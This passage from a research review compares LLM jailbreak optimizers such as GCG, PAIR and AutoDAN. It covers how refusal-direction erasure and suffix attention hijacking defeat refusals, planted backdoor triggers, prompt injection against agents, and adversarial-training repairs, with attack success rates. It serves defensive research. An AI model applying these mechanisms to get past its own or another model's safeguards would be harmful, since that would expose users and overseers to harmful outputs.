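where $m$ is the number of successful prompts. A score of 0 means that all the embeddings point in the same direction. The table shows scores and success rates against GPT-5.2.

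| Attack | Diversity | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| EvoSynth (several cooperating models) | 0.820 | 99.0% |
| PAIR | 0.787 | 38.5% |
| AutoDAN | 0.599 | 2.0% |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.528 | 11.0% |
| Mousetrap (nested puzzles) | 0.174 | 97.5% |
| CodeAttack | 0.108 | 22.0% |
| CipherChat (ciphers) | 0.055 | 14.5% |

The diversity of an attack's prompts poorly predicts how many requests it breaks. Mousetrap scores far below PAIR on diversity because its prompts share so much text, yet it broke more than twice as many requests. PAIR's more varied prompts could have added at most 2.5 points to Mousetrap's coverage of GPT-5.2.

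The formula compares an attack's prompts only with one another, so two attacks can both score high on diversity and still break the same requests. Two fixed templates can also each score near 0 and break entirely different requests.

The score also depends on what the requests are about, because of the weakness in embeddings that Song and colleagues measured. PAIR rewrites the whole prompt around the subject, so its prompts spread out in embedding space even if they all use the same trick. CodeAttack puts each request inside a long fixed template, so its prompts look alike regardless of subject. Comparing prompts for the same request, as Tava did, would remove the effect of subject but would still measure wording.

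Some of the diversity scores are based on very few prompts. The success rates come in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests a test set of 200 requests. AutoDAN's 2.0% would be four broken requests. Rainbow Teaming, a search designed to produce varied prompts, received a diversity score below 0.001, but its success rate was 0.5%, which would be one request. If the diversity calculation used one prompt per broken request, Rainbow Teaming had no second prompt to compare with the first.

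## Do different optimizers exploit different weaknesses in the model?

Comparing success sets or the wording of prompts can't show whether optimizers exploit different weaknesses. Researchers have looked for better evidence inside the model, in the tokens that successful attacks use, and in models with deliberately planted weaknesses.

Some researchers think that successful attacks all produce the same internal change, such as weakening a signal that makes the model refuse. If so, one strong optimizer could find most of the model's weaknesses. Others think that each kind of attack works through its own mechanism, in which case a search that exposes one weakness may reveal little about the rest.

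### Evidence for a shared cause

A language model processes a prompt in layers. At every layer it holds a row of numbers for each token, called an activation, which later layers read and add to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared activations on 128 harmful requests $H$ and 128 harmless ones $B$. At a given layer and token position, the difference between the two averages is

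$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x(t),$$

where $x(t)$ is the activation for prompt $t$. They computed $r$ at every layer and at each formatting token that follows the request, then kept the version that best controlled refusal. To erase this refusal direction, they removed the part of every activation that lies along it:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r} \cdot x),$$

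where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. If $\hat{r}$ is (0.6, 0.8) and an activation is (2, 1), the part along $\hat{r}$ has length 2, and erasing it leaves (0.8, −0.6).

They tried this on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. With the direction erased, the models complied with harmful requests that they normally refused. When $r$ was added at a single layer, the models refused harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts a direction from Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B in nearly the same way, but contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it didn't. This seems cleaner, since a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests may combine recognizing harm with deciding to refuse.

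Attacks don't necessarily act on a direction that can switch refusal off. Arditi and colleagues examined this briefly, using an optimized suffix on the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. They found that the suffix kept the refusal direction from spreading to later tokens, but they describe this part of the work as preliminary.

Evidence comparing several attacks is scarcer. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu et al., 2024) cites a study by Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky as showing that different jailbreak methods share similar activation vectors. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser et al., 2024) cites the same study but notes that such vectors gave only limited control over the model's behavior. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) splits activations into many separate features and reports that the features behind refusal overlap by more than 60%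 between sets of harmful requests. Because this compares requests rather than attacks, it doesn't show that different attacks suppress the same features.

Arditi and colleagues also built the erasure into the models' weights and compared the resulting attack success rate with published results for GCG and PAIR on 159 HarmBench requests. The table includes a version of GCG that optimizes one suffix for many requests. All columns but the last use each model's default system prompt.

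| Model | Direction erased | GCG, one suffix for many requests | GCG, one suffix per request | PAIR | Direction erased, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 20.0% | 34.5% | 7.5% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 8.7% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 5.5% | 36.0% | 7.5% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 73.3% | 79.5% | 58.0% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 75.5% | 83.5% | 51.5% | 74.8% |

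The shared suffix did about as well as erasing the refusal direction on every model, as expected if it worked mainly by weakening that direction. Suffixes optimized for a single request did much better on Llama 2, breaking 36.0% of requests on the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 4.4% for erasure. If these suffixes worked only by erasing the refusal direction, erasing it completely should have done at least as well.

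Erasing the refusal direction was far more effective without Llama 2's system prompt, which contains safety instructions. With the prompt, the model evidently has another way to withhold harmful answers, which GCG sometimes overcomes. A GCG suffix tuned to a single request may also force the model to begin complying with that request, or it may push the activation past zero along the refusal direction, which erasure can't do. Measuring the activation along that direction while the model reads these suffixes would help distinguish these explanations.

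### Evidence for separate causes

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* reports that GCG suffixes have an unusual effect on attention, which depends on the few formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply. In 1,000 successful attacks on Gemma 2 2B, the researchers prevented those tokens from attending to the suffix. Nearly all the attacks then failed, even when the researchers forced the reply to begin with a word such as "Sure". Blocking attention still defeated most attacks when they supplied a whole compliant opening, so the suffix must do more than produce that opening.

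The reverse experiment used 300 pairs of one failed and one successful attack on the same request. Copying the attention output at the formatting tokens from each successful attack into its failed counterpart made most of the failed attacks succeed.

To measure how much a suffix contributes, they split the attention output $y$ at the last token before the reply into parts that come from different stretches of the prompt. The dominance of the suffix is

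$$D_{\text{suffix}} = \frac{y_{\text{suffix}} \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2},$$

and the values for all parts of the prompt add up to 1. If the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0), so the suffix has a dominance of 0.75 and the request 0.25.

Across 30 harmful requests, GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as any other kind of suffix tested, including a hand-written jailbreak that tells the model to cooperate. In one example, the request began to lose influence after about the seventh layer, and the suffix became dominant after about the fifteenth. Suffixes that worked on more requests showed this effect more strongly. Rewarding the effect during GCG's search produced suffixes that worked on up to five times as many requests, which suggests that the effect helps suffixes succeed.

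GCG therefore relies on this effect much more than a hand-written jailbreak does. But GCG was the only optimizer in this comparison. PGD or random search might produce suffixes with the same effect if given the same loss and number of free tokens. The cause would then be the objective or the search space rather than the search rule. The effect is also consistent with the shared-cause view, because crowding out the request could weaken the refusal direction.

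Kirch and colleagues make the broadest case for separate causes. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts, which gave 10,800 attempts including the unmodified prompts, and ran them on five open models: Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Ministral 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They then trained probes, which were either linear classifiers or small neural networks, to predict whether an attempt would succeed from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt.

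When the training and test data contained the same attack methods, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on Gemma and Qwen. Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the one left out. Mean accuracy was mostly below 70%, and individual results often fell below chance. Accuracy on held-out attacks was consistently better for Ministral, which had no safety training. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks exploit features with little or no overlap.

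That conclusion goes further than the result allows, because a probe can do well without detecting why an attack works. Suppose one template succeeds on 90% of requests and another on 10%. A probe that only recognizes the template will be right 90% of the time if it predicts success for the first and failure for the second. It would have no useful basis for predictions about a third template, even if all three attacks weaken the same refusal signal. Accuracy below chance fits this explanation, since a new template may resemble one that usually failed. A fairer test would measure whether the probe can separate successes from failures within a single attack, where the template is always the same.

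The study also covers few optimizers. Most of its 35 methods are fixed templates or encodings, such as personas and altered spelling. The 35 include GCG and AutoDAN, but the researchers describe all of the methods as model-agnostic, so the optimized prompts weren't tailored to each target. The most successful attack on all five models was hand-written.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that different jailbreaks have something in common. Kirch and colleagues used their probes to alter a model's activations while it answered 100 requests that contained no jailbreak. Pushing activations toward what a neural-network probe associated with success nearly doubled the attack success rate, so what the probe learned from jailbreak prompts can't have been tied entirely to their wording. They acknowledge that universal features may exist in a form their probes can't detect.

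A causal test would be more informative than probes or success rates. An evaluator could measure the strength of the refusal direction on a plain request, restore that strength while the model reads an attack prompt, and see whether the model refuses again. If refusal returned for GCG's prompts but not for PAIR's, the two attacks would succeed for different reasons. If it returned for both, both would work at least partly by weakening the refusal direction, though they might weaken it in different ways.

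### How both views can be right

A simple model of refusal shows how attacks can share one step and differ in another. Suppose a language model separately adds up the evidence for refusing and the evidence for complying, and refuses when the evidence for refusing is greater.

| Prompt | Evidence for refusing | Evidence for complying | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 5 | 1 | 4 | Refuses |
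| Request in an encoding | 1 | 2 | −1 | Complies |
| Request with an optimized suffix | 5 | 6 | −1 | Complies |

A researcher who measured only the difference would find that the two attacks cause the same internal change. Measuring the evidence for refusing would show that the encoding, unlike the suffix, hides the harm. Teaching the model to recognize the encoding would stop only the first attack, while raising the threshold for compliance could stop both. Whether the two attacks belong to one failure class therefore depends partly on where the repair acts.

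He, Xu and colleagues studied seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models. They trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless versions of them, then applied the probes to jailbreak prompts layer by layer. The probes classified most attacks as safe in roughly the first ten layers, but the results varied by attack in the last ten or so. On Llama 2 7B, the probes still classified three attacks that wrap the request in a prepared scenario as safe in the final layers, but classified prompts from AutoDAN and PAIR as harmful.

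The divergence in late layers is better evidence than the agreement in early ones. On Llama 2 7B, the probes reached about 99% accuracy only from around the tenth layer, so their early readings are the least reliable. The probes were also trained on short, plain requests, and they may label any long or unusual text as safe.

The researchers also identified two attention heads, components that move information between tokens, that contribute strongly to the first word of the reply. The refusal head promotes words such as "Sorry", and the compliance head promotes compliant openings. The table shows their activity in two models, scaled so that 1 is the refusal head's level on an ordinary harmful request and the compliance head's level on an ordinary harmless one.

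| Prompt | Llama 2 7B, compliance | Llama 2 7B, refusal | Llama 3 8B, compliance | Llama 3 8B, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 | −0.34 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| ReNeLLM | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
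| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| CodeChameleon (code) | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.43 |

He, Xu and colleagues conclude that every attack suppresses refusal and strengthens compliance. But their own figures show that the refusal head stayed fully active under GCG and PAIR on Llama 2 7B. These two attacks resemble the optimized suffix in the simple model, while DeepInception is closer to the encoding.

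The choice of optimizer doesn't predict this pattern. GCG and PAIR search in very different ways, yet their values are almost identical on Llama 2 7B and close on Llama 3 8B. AutoDAN shares GCG's loss but hardly activates the compliance head. Ready-made scenarios seem to predict the pattern better, since the three attacks that use them all weaken the refusal head on both Llama models. But this doesn't hold on Vicuna 7B, where the refusal head was at full strength for ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon, while PAIR reduced it to 0.69.

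Two heads are also a small part of a model. The researchers chose them by calculating how much each head contributes to particular words, and did not switch any heads off to test whether refusal disappeared. When they translated activations into words layer by layer, an example from GCG ended with compliant words ranked highest, whereas one from PAIR showed only words of refusal. Attacks with the same readings on both heads can therefore differ elsewhere in the model. The researchers report correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between the probes' safety scores for a prompt and the two heads' responses. Some of that correlation is built in, because they used the probes' safe-to-harmful direction to choose the words with which they found the heads.

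Measurements at the first word of the reply also miss attacks that succeed later. In one AutoDAN example, the model began with a refusal and then answered anyway. The refusal head was strongly active at the start and faded as the reply went on. This may help explain AutoDAN's low compliance values, since it starts from hand-written jailbreaks, and some jailbreaks of this kind ask for an ordinary reply followed by an unrestricted one. Comparing weaknesses across optimizers would require measuring throughout the reply.

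### Rare token pairs

The text of successful attacks is easier to study than the model's activations. Boreiko and colleagues built a perplexity filter that can also show which pairs of neighboring tokens an attack depends on. They found that random search on Llama 2 7B relied heavily on pairs that never occur in the text used to build the filter. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same attack used much more common pairs, even when it didn't have to get past the filter.

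They suggest that Llama 3.1's safety training may have included adversarial prompts, which made the model more robust to gibberish. If so, the same optimizer found a different weakness because the developer had fixed the old one. Consistent with this, filtering out rare pairs lowered random search's success rate from 82% to 63% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 97% to 96% on Llama 3.1 8B, so unseen pairs apparently contributed to random search's success on the older model.

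The difference may also come from how the researchers counted token pairs. They used Llama 2's tokens for every model, although Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary about four times as large. A single Llama 3.1 token often splits into several Llama 2 tokens, and the pairs inside it are common because they occur in ordinary words. Random Llama 3.1 suffixes would therefore look more natural by this measure than random Llama 2 suffixes. Scoring random suffixes from both vocabularies would show how much of the difference this explains.

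Boreiko and colleagues also traced token pairs to the kinds of text they come from. On Llama 2 7B, the version of GCG adapted to the filter used more pairs typical of Reddit, and fewer typical of computer code, than the collection as a whole. Adapted random search stayed closer to the overall mix. This difference may come from how the researchers adapted the two optimizers. They restricted random search to the 100,000 most likely pairs, which forces its output toward common text, while GCG only had to pass the filter. The paper's appendix describes GCG's pairs on Llama 2 7B as closely matching the collection, which is hard to reconcile with the main text.

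Even a real difference in token pairs would be a difference between prompts, and not necessarily between weaknesses.

### Models with planted triggers

Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's weaknesses to compare a search against. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, therefore used models with deliberately planted weaknesses. The organizers fine-tuned Pythia, a family of open language models, to produce certain target texts when given certain trigger texts. Each model contained 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 targets. Entrants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

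Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe two scores. Forcing success measures how closely the model's output matches the target when the model reads a submitted trigger. Recall measures how closely the submitted triggers match the planted ones. For a target with planted triggers $Y$ and submitted triggers $X$,

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{y \in Y} \max_{x \in X} \mathrm{BLEU}(x, y),$$

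where BLEU scores the overlap in words and short phrases from 0 to 1. A recall of 0.17 therefore doesn't mean that the search found 17% of the triggers. An entry could get that score by recovering one trigger in six exactly, or by recovering none and sharing a few words with each.

The table shows results for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. UAT is a token-swapping attack from 2019 that combines gradients with beam search.

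| Method | Forcing success | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| UAT | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| GCG, public code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

Most entrants achieved near-perfect forcing success, and even simple gradient-free evolutionary searches found strings that worked. Recall stayed low throughout. According to Maloyan and colleagues, randomly drawn sentences that resemble the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17, because they share some words with the planted triggers by chance. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, gives the baseline as 0.14. The winning entry's recall was therefore at most 0.027 above chance, and may not have been above chance at all.

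A method's forcing success is also a poor predictor of its recall. ARCA was second-best at producing the targets but had the lowest recall, while UAT was the worst at producing them and had the second-highest recall. The winning team's version of GCG had about 14 times the forcing success of the public code, but its recall was only 0.058 higher.

Even that small gain might not reflect any progress toward the planted triggers. One team, which included Thompson and Sklar, noticed that searches converged much faster when they started from a known trigger for a different target. The team therefore started its searches from known triggers, and later also from strings that earlier searches had found. Suffixes that start as real triggers may keep some of the original wording, which would raise recall without recovering anything new.

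A stronger optimizer might not have helped, because the planted triggers often weren't even local optima. Small changes to a planted trigger easily produced strings that scored better on the objective, so an optimizer that reached the trigger would have tended to move away from it. The entrants tried several other objectives, but none singled out the planted triggers. In the models for the final phase, the organizers made the planted triggers somewhat harder to improve on, but it was often still possible with more steps.

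The result is a strong reason not to treat a search's success rate as a measure of how many of the model's vulnerabilities it found. An evaluator who ran the most successful search would have correctly reported that nearly every target was reachable, but would have learned almost nothing about which texts had been planted to reach them. Adding a second optimizer with the same objective might have found more strings that worked without bringing the evaluator closer to the planted triggers. The evaluator also had help that is rarely available in practice, including the exact target texts and examples of real triggers.

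But recall compares only text, so it would miss a found string that activates the same internal association as a planted trigger without sharing any of its words. The faster convergence from other triggers may reflect some common structure, although Maloyan and colleagues found no obvious relation between the texts. Running the found strings on the original Pythia model would be a useful check. If they produced the targets there too, they would be exploiting a general susceptibility to token forcing, unrelated to the planted triggers. Planted triggers are also narrower than many natural weaknesses. A model vulnerable to role play will comply with many different role-play prompts, so a search is more likely to find one.

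Maloyan suggests that the gap between recall and forcing success grows with model size, because larger models have more ways to encode a trigger, but the experiments didn't include models with more than 1.4 billion parameters.

Some later methods find candidate triggers without searching for inputs that force a known output, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the response. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that a model trained on a trigger and its response may recite both. The method compares a suspect model with a clean one and keeps the tokens whose probability at the start of a text differs most between them. The suspect model then continues from each of these tokens, and the method flags any long run of words that the model produces with near certainty.

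Ordinary memorized text can look like a planted trigger, so a verification stage alters each candidate slightly, such as by changing capital letters or inserting punctuation. A planted trigger should still produce its response after these changes, while a false candidate should not. The stage also appends a harmless instruction, such as a request to be concise, but the paper is inconsistent about the expected result. According to one passage, real triggers should survive this addition, but according to another, they should fail.

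Bhasin and colleagues tested the full method on 12 versions of Llama 2 7B, six of which had planted triggers, and describe the results as promising. The method depends on the model having memorized a fixed response. They also studied five models in which a planted trigger switches off refusals in general, which is closer to what a jailbreak does. Finding triggers in those models would have required significant changes to the method, so they tested only whether verification could distinguish the planted triggers from working strings that contestants had already found.

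## Does repairing what one optimizer found stop the others?

Repairing a model against one attack can help test whether another attack exploits the same weakness. Suppose a developer trains a model to withstand attack A, then runs attack B on the repaired model. If B now fails too, the two attacks probably share a failure class. If B works as well as before, they probably exploit different weaknesses. This is better evidence than an overlap between the cases where A and B succeed, because the developer changes the supposed cause and measures the effect.

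A convenient measure is the relative fall in B's attack success rate,

$$F_B = 1 - \frac{r'_B}{r_B},$$

where $r_B$ is the rate before the repair and $r'_B$ is the rate after it. An attack that drops from 60% to 15% has a relative fall of 75%.

A large fall in attack success proves little if the repaired model refuses everything. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, studied how defenses change a model's probability of refusing harmful and harmless queries, mostly on models that accept images. Some defenses raise both probabilities, which the paper calls a safety shift, while others widen the gap between them, which it calls harmfulness discrimination. Fine-tuning mostly caused a safety shift. On one test set, it raised the share of harmful queries that a 7-billion-parameter model resisted from 14% to 50%, but lowered the share of harmless queries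 it answered from 97% to 88%. A safety shift makes a model somewhat more resistant to almost any attack, whatever weakness the attack exploits.

A small fall in optimizer B's success rate after training on optimizer A's prompts can also mislead, because both optimizers may have found the same weakness. Training may teach the model to recognize A's prompts without removing the weakness, so B can still exploit it with different wording.

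B also has to run a new search against the repaired model, because replaying its old prompts can make the repair look much more effective than it is. *MixAT* (2025) studies adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks that an optimizer generates. PAIR prompts written for the original Zephyr 7B succeeded on 15% of requests when replayed on a repaired copy. When PAIR attacked the repaired copy directly, it succeeded on 55%.

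### A model trained against GCG

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, trained a model called R2D2 to resist GCG. A full GCG run took 20 minutes per request, far too slow to repeat at every training step, so they kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and improved them gradually. At each of 500 steps, the method draws eight prompts from the pool, runs five steps of GCG on each, and updates the model with the loss

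$$-\log\big(1 - p(t \mid x)\big) \;-\; \log p(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x) \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{chat}}.$$

Here $x$ is the attack prompt, $t$ is the reply GCG optimizes the prompt to produce, and $t_{\text{refusal}}$ is a fixed refusal. The first term penalizes the model for making $t$ likely. It is 0.69 when $t$ has a probability of 50% and 0.01 when the probability is 1%. The last term is ordinary chat training, meant to keep the model useful.

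The table compares R2D2 with Zephyr 7B on all 400 text requests in HarmBench. Zephyr 7B has the same base model and similar chat training, but no safety training.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 65.8% | 14.2% | 78% |
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 92% |
| PEZ | 62.5% | 2.9% | 95% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 77% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% | 79% |
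| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 18% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9% |

The repair nearly stopped GCG but hardly affected PAIR and TAP. Mazeika and colleagues observe that robustness improved least against attacks unlike GCG, and suggest that training may need to include several different attacks.

Teaching the model to refuse plain requests would have produced most of the large falls in success for PEZ and hand-written jailbreaks, because on Zephyr neither did noticeably better than simply asking. But PAIR and TAP succeed on R2D2 far more often than plain requests do, so they must be exploiting something the training left in place.

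R2D2 may also have learned to refuse requests that contain strings like GCG's. HarmBench includes 100 requests that come with a passage of background text. R2D2 complied with 48% of these when asked plainly, but with only 21% when GCG added its optimized string.

The training also did not fully remove the weakness to optimized tokens. ADC, the relaxed search by Hu and colleagues, still succeeded on about a quarter of requests to R2D2. An evaluator who tested the repair with GCG alone would have overestimated how complete it was.

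Making R2D2 resistant also made it less useful in ways the original tests did not detect. Mazeika and colleagues checked its usefulness with a test of conversation and general knowledge, where it scored 6.0 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for a similar model. *MixAT* reports that R2D2 answered only 30% of 40 harmless questions phrased like HarmBench requests, while Zephyr answered all of them. In the same study, PAIR got R2D2 to comply with 7.5% of 40 HarmBench requests, but with 87.5% of 40 harmful requests from another collection. This variation makes the exact size of the drop in PAIR's success rate on R2D2 uncertain, although PAIR could clearly still break the model.

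### Changing the optimizer or moving the string

The R2D2 comparison varied several things at once, because PAIR differs from GCG in its search space and objective as well as its search rule. Howe and colleagues ran a cleaner test on classifiers, such as a spam detector. They repeatedly attacked each model with GCG, which added ten tokens to the end of the text, and trained it on the results. On several tasks, five rounds of this training cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

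The protection against GCG carried over to BEAST, which also adds tokens at the end of the text but builds its string from left to right. This was true for models of every size, and protection against BEAST increased as protection against GCG did. But the protection didn't carry over to GCG when the string came at the front of the text. When the string came 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller models kept much less.

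For this repair, then, the position of the string mattered more than the optimizer that found it. It seems unlikely that a classifier's weakness to ten optimized tokens is a different weakness when those tokens come first. More probably, the models had learned to discount odd text at the end. A repair can therefore fail to stop an attack because the repair is narrow, even when the two attacks exploit the same weakness. (Howe and colleagues ran the test with the string at the front only once per model, because of its cost.)

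BEAST was also the weaker attack, so it was easier to stop. In the other direction, training on random tokens cut GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and helped larger models less. A fair test of whether two attacks exploit the same weakness should therefore repair what each attack finds in turn and rerun the other.

### Training on perturbed embeddings

Running GCG during training is expensive, so later work mostly attacks the model in embedding space, where there are no tokens to round. Continuous adversarial training takes a harmful request, looks for the small change to its embeddings that does most to produce a harmful reply, and trains the model to refuse anyway:

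$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(\theta,\, e(x) + \delta\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $e(x)$ is the request's embeddings, $\delta$ is the change, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed. Latent adversarial training does the same to the model's internal activations. *MixAT* estimates that embedding training costs about $20 for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with $192 for R2D2's method.

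*MixAT* compares these repairs with training on requests paraphrased by PAP, the persuasion attack. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on 40 HarmBench requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. The last row uses 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process.

| Attack | No repair | Embedding training | Paraphrase training | Latent training | Paraphrases with perturbed embeddings |
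|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 25.0% | 0.0% | 22.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 47.5% | 7.5% | 52.5% | 0.0% | 22.5% |
| AutoDAN | 22.5% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 82.5% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| PAP | 45.0% | 30.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| TAP | 47.5% | 47.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 67.5% | 70.0% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| At least one attack | 90.0% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
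| *Harmless requests answered* | 98.0% | 48.4% | 84.4% | 63.6% | 40.0% |

Embedding training stopped most of GCG's attacks but none of PAIR's or TAP's. Paraphrase training cut the effectiveness of PAIR and TAP by about two thirds and did not weaken GCG, so PAIR and TAP aren't simply stronger attacks that survive any repair. Together, these results are the best evidence so far that token search and LLM-driven attacks exploit at least partly different weaknesses.

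A general tendency to refuse can't explain the result either. After embedding training, the model rejected half of the harmless requests, yet PAIR still succeeded on 70% of the harmful ones.

The results on other models are less consistent. Embedding training reduced GCG's success rate much more than PAIR's on two larger Qwen 2.5 models. On Zephyr, three PAIR runs against the same repaired model had success rates of 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0%, so a single run is weak evidence. Paraphrase training worked in the expected direction on Zephyr and on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. But on the 32-billion-parameter version it clearly helped only against PAP, the attack used in the training, whose success rate fell from 60% to 35%. PAIR still succeeded on 92.5% of requests and GCG on 80%.

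The attacks split by whether they change the wording of the request. GCG, AutoDAN and the hand-written jailbreaks, which embedding training stopped, add text around the request and leave its wording alone, whereas PAP, TAP and PAIR reword it. Readability doesn't explain the split, because AutoDAN and the hand-written jailbreaks are readable and GCG's text is gibberish. The same grouping appears on all four models in the study's main comparison. The training would naturally produce this grouping, because a slightly perturbed request is still close to the original wording. The model may have learned to refuse that wording wherever it appears, which would also explain why it rejects harmless questions that sound alarming.

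If that explanation is correct, these failure classes differ mainly in whether the attack can reword the request, not in which search rule it uses. An evolutionary attack that rewords requests should then behave like PAIR under these repairs. Adding a GCG suffix to an already reworded request would also test the explanation, since embedding training should protect much less against that combination.

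Embedding training cut GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5%, even though the model trained only on small embedding changes that correspond to no real text, never on an optimized suffix. This suggests that continuous and token-level searches find much the same weakness, although rounding an individual embedding attack to real tokens may ruin it.

### Does training on internal states reach further?

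If very different prompts cause the same change inside the model, as some of the work on refusal directions suggests, latent training should protect against more kinds of attack. The results for the Llama 3 model in the table fit this expectation. Its developers' training reduced GCG's success rate to 0%, TAP's to 10% and PAIR's to 20%, and the model still answered nearly two thirds of the borderline harmless requests.

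But the *MixAT* researchers couldn't reproduce this with the public code. After their own latent training of Llama 3, PAIR still succeeded 37.5% of the time and hand-written jailbreaks 52.5%. On Zephyr, PAIR and TAP both succeeded 85% of the time after one version of the training. Another version reduced both to about 30%, but the model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 56% to 23%, slightly below guessing. The protection seems to depend heavily on how the training is done.

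An attacker that learns can also get past latent adversarial training. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025), an LLM-driven attacker starts with ideas that another model extracted from research papers on jailbreaks, then develops its own. After one round of training, it succeeded on 73% of requests to one defended model. Its attacks, each a single message, also worked on 57% of requests to a model with latent adversarial training.

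*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) proposes training a defense on simulated jailbroken activations, which the method finds without any examples of jailbreaks. Earlier defenses that adjust activations often fail on attacks outside their training examples, so this one aims not to depend on known attacks.

The last column of the Llama 3 table shows a more direct solution. *MixAT*'s method perturbs the embeddings of both plain and paraphrased requests, which reduced the share of requests broken by at least one attack from 90% to 25%. GCG remained the most successful attack, at 22.5%. Adding GCG prompts to a tenth of the training reduced GCG's success rate to 2.5% and the combined figure to 15%, but training took several times as long.

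Much of this protection could come from refusing too often, since the repaired Llama 3 answered only 40% of the harmless requests. On Zephyr, though, three training runs ended with the same 12.5% combined attack success rate, while the share of harmless requests answered ranged from 63% to 88%. The extra refusals don't seem to have been needed for the protection, at least on that model.

The repair also worked better when the researchers updated the training attacks as the model changed. When they generated all the attacks against the original Llama 3, the combined success rate was 52.5% instead of 25%. Training can introduce new failures that a search against the original model wouldn't find.

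### When the training attacks are too similar

Attackers trained only for success tend to settle on a few prompts, and a repair based on those prompts may be just as narrow. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a case in which adding such attacks, clustered on two templates, to a model's training raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. In a pilot experiment, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to resist injections, using hand-written attacks and attacks from RL-Hammer, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write successful injections. The trained model resisted attacks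 like those in its training but did worse on a family of attacks it had not seen.

The original paper supports a more modest conclusion than the two percentages suggest. They correspond to 108 and 129 of the study's 420 test cases, and some of that difference could be chance. The comparison also appears to be with the model before any adversarial training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of RL-Hammer's attacks. Across all the unseen hand-written attacks, average success fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. The repair carried over to most of them, but the average obscures one family for which it didn't.

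Changing what the model learned from the attacks helped more. He, Wang and colleagues added a reasoning step in which the model checks whether its next action follows from the user's task. Average success for the unseen attacks then fell to 4.2%. An evolutionary search that adapted to each version of the model succeeded in 57.5% of 40 cases before training, 40% after ordinary adversarial training, and 27.5% with the reasoning step. All these attacks try to make the agent act on something its user didn't ask for, so a repair can treat them as one failure class if it targets that behavior rather than the attacks' wording.

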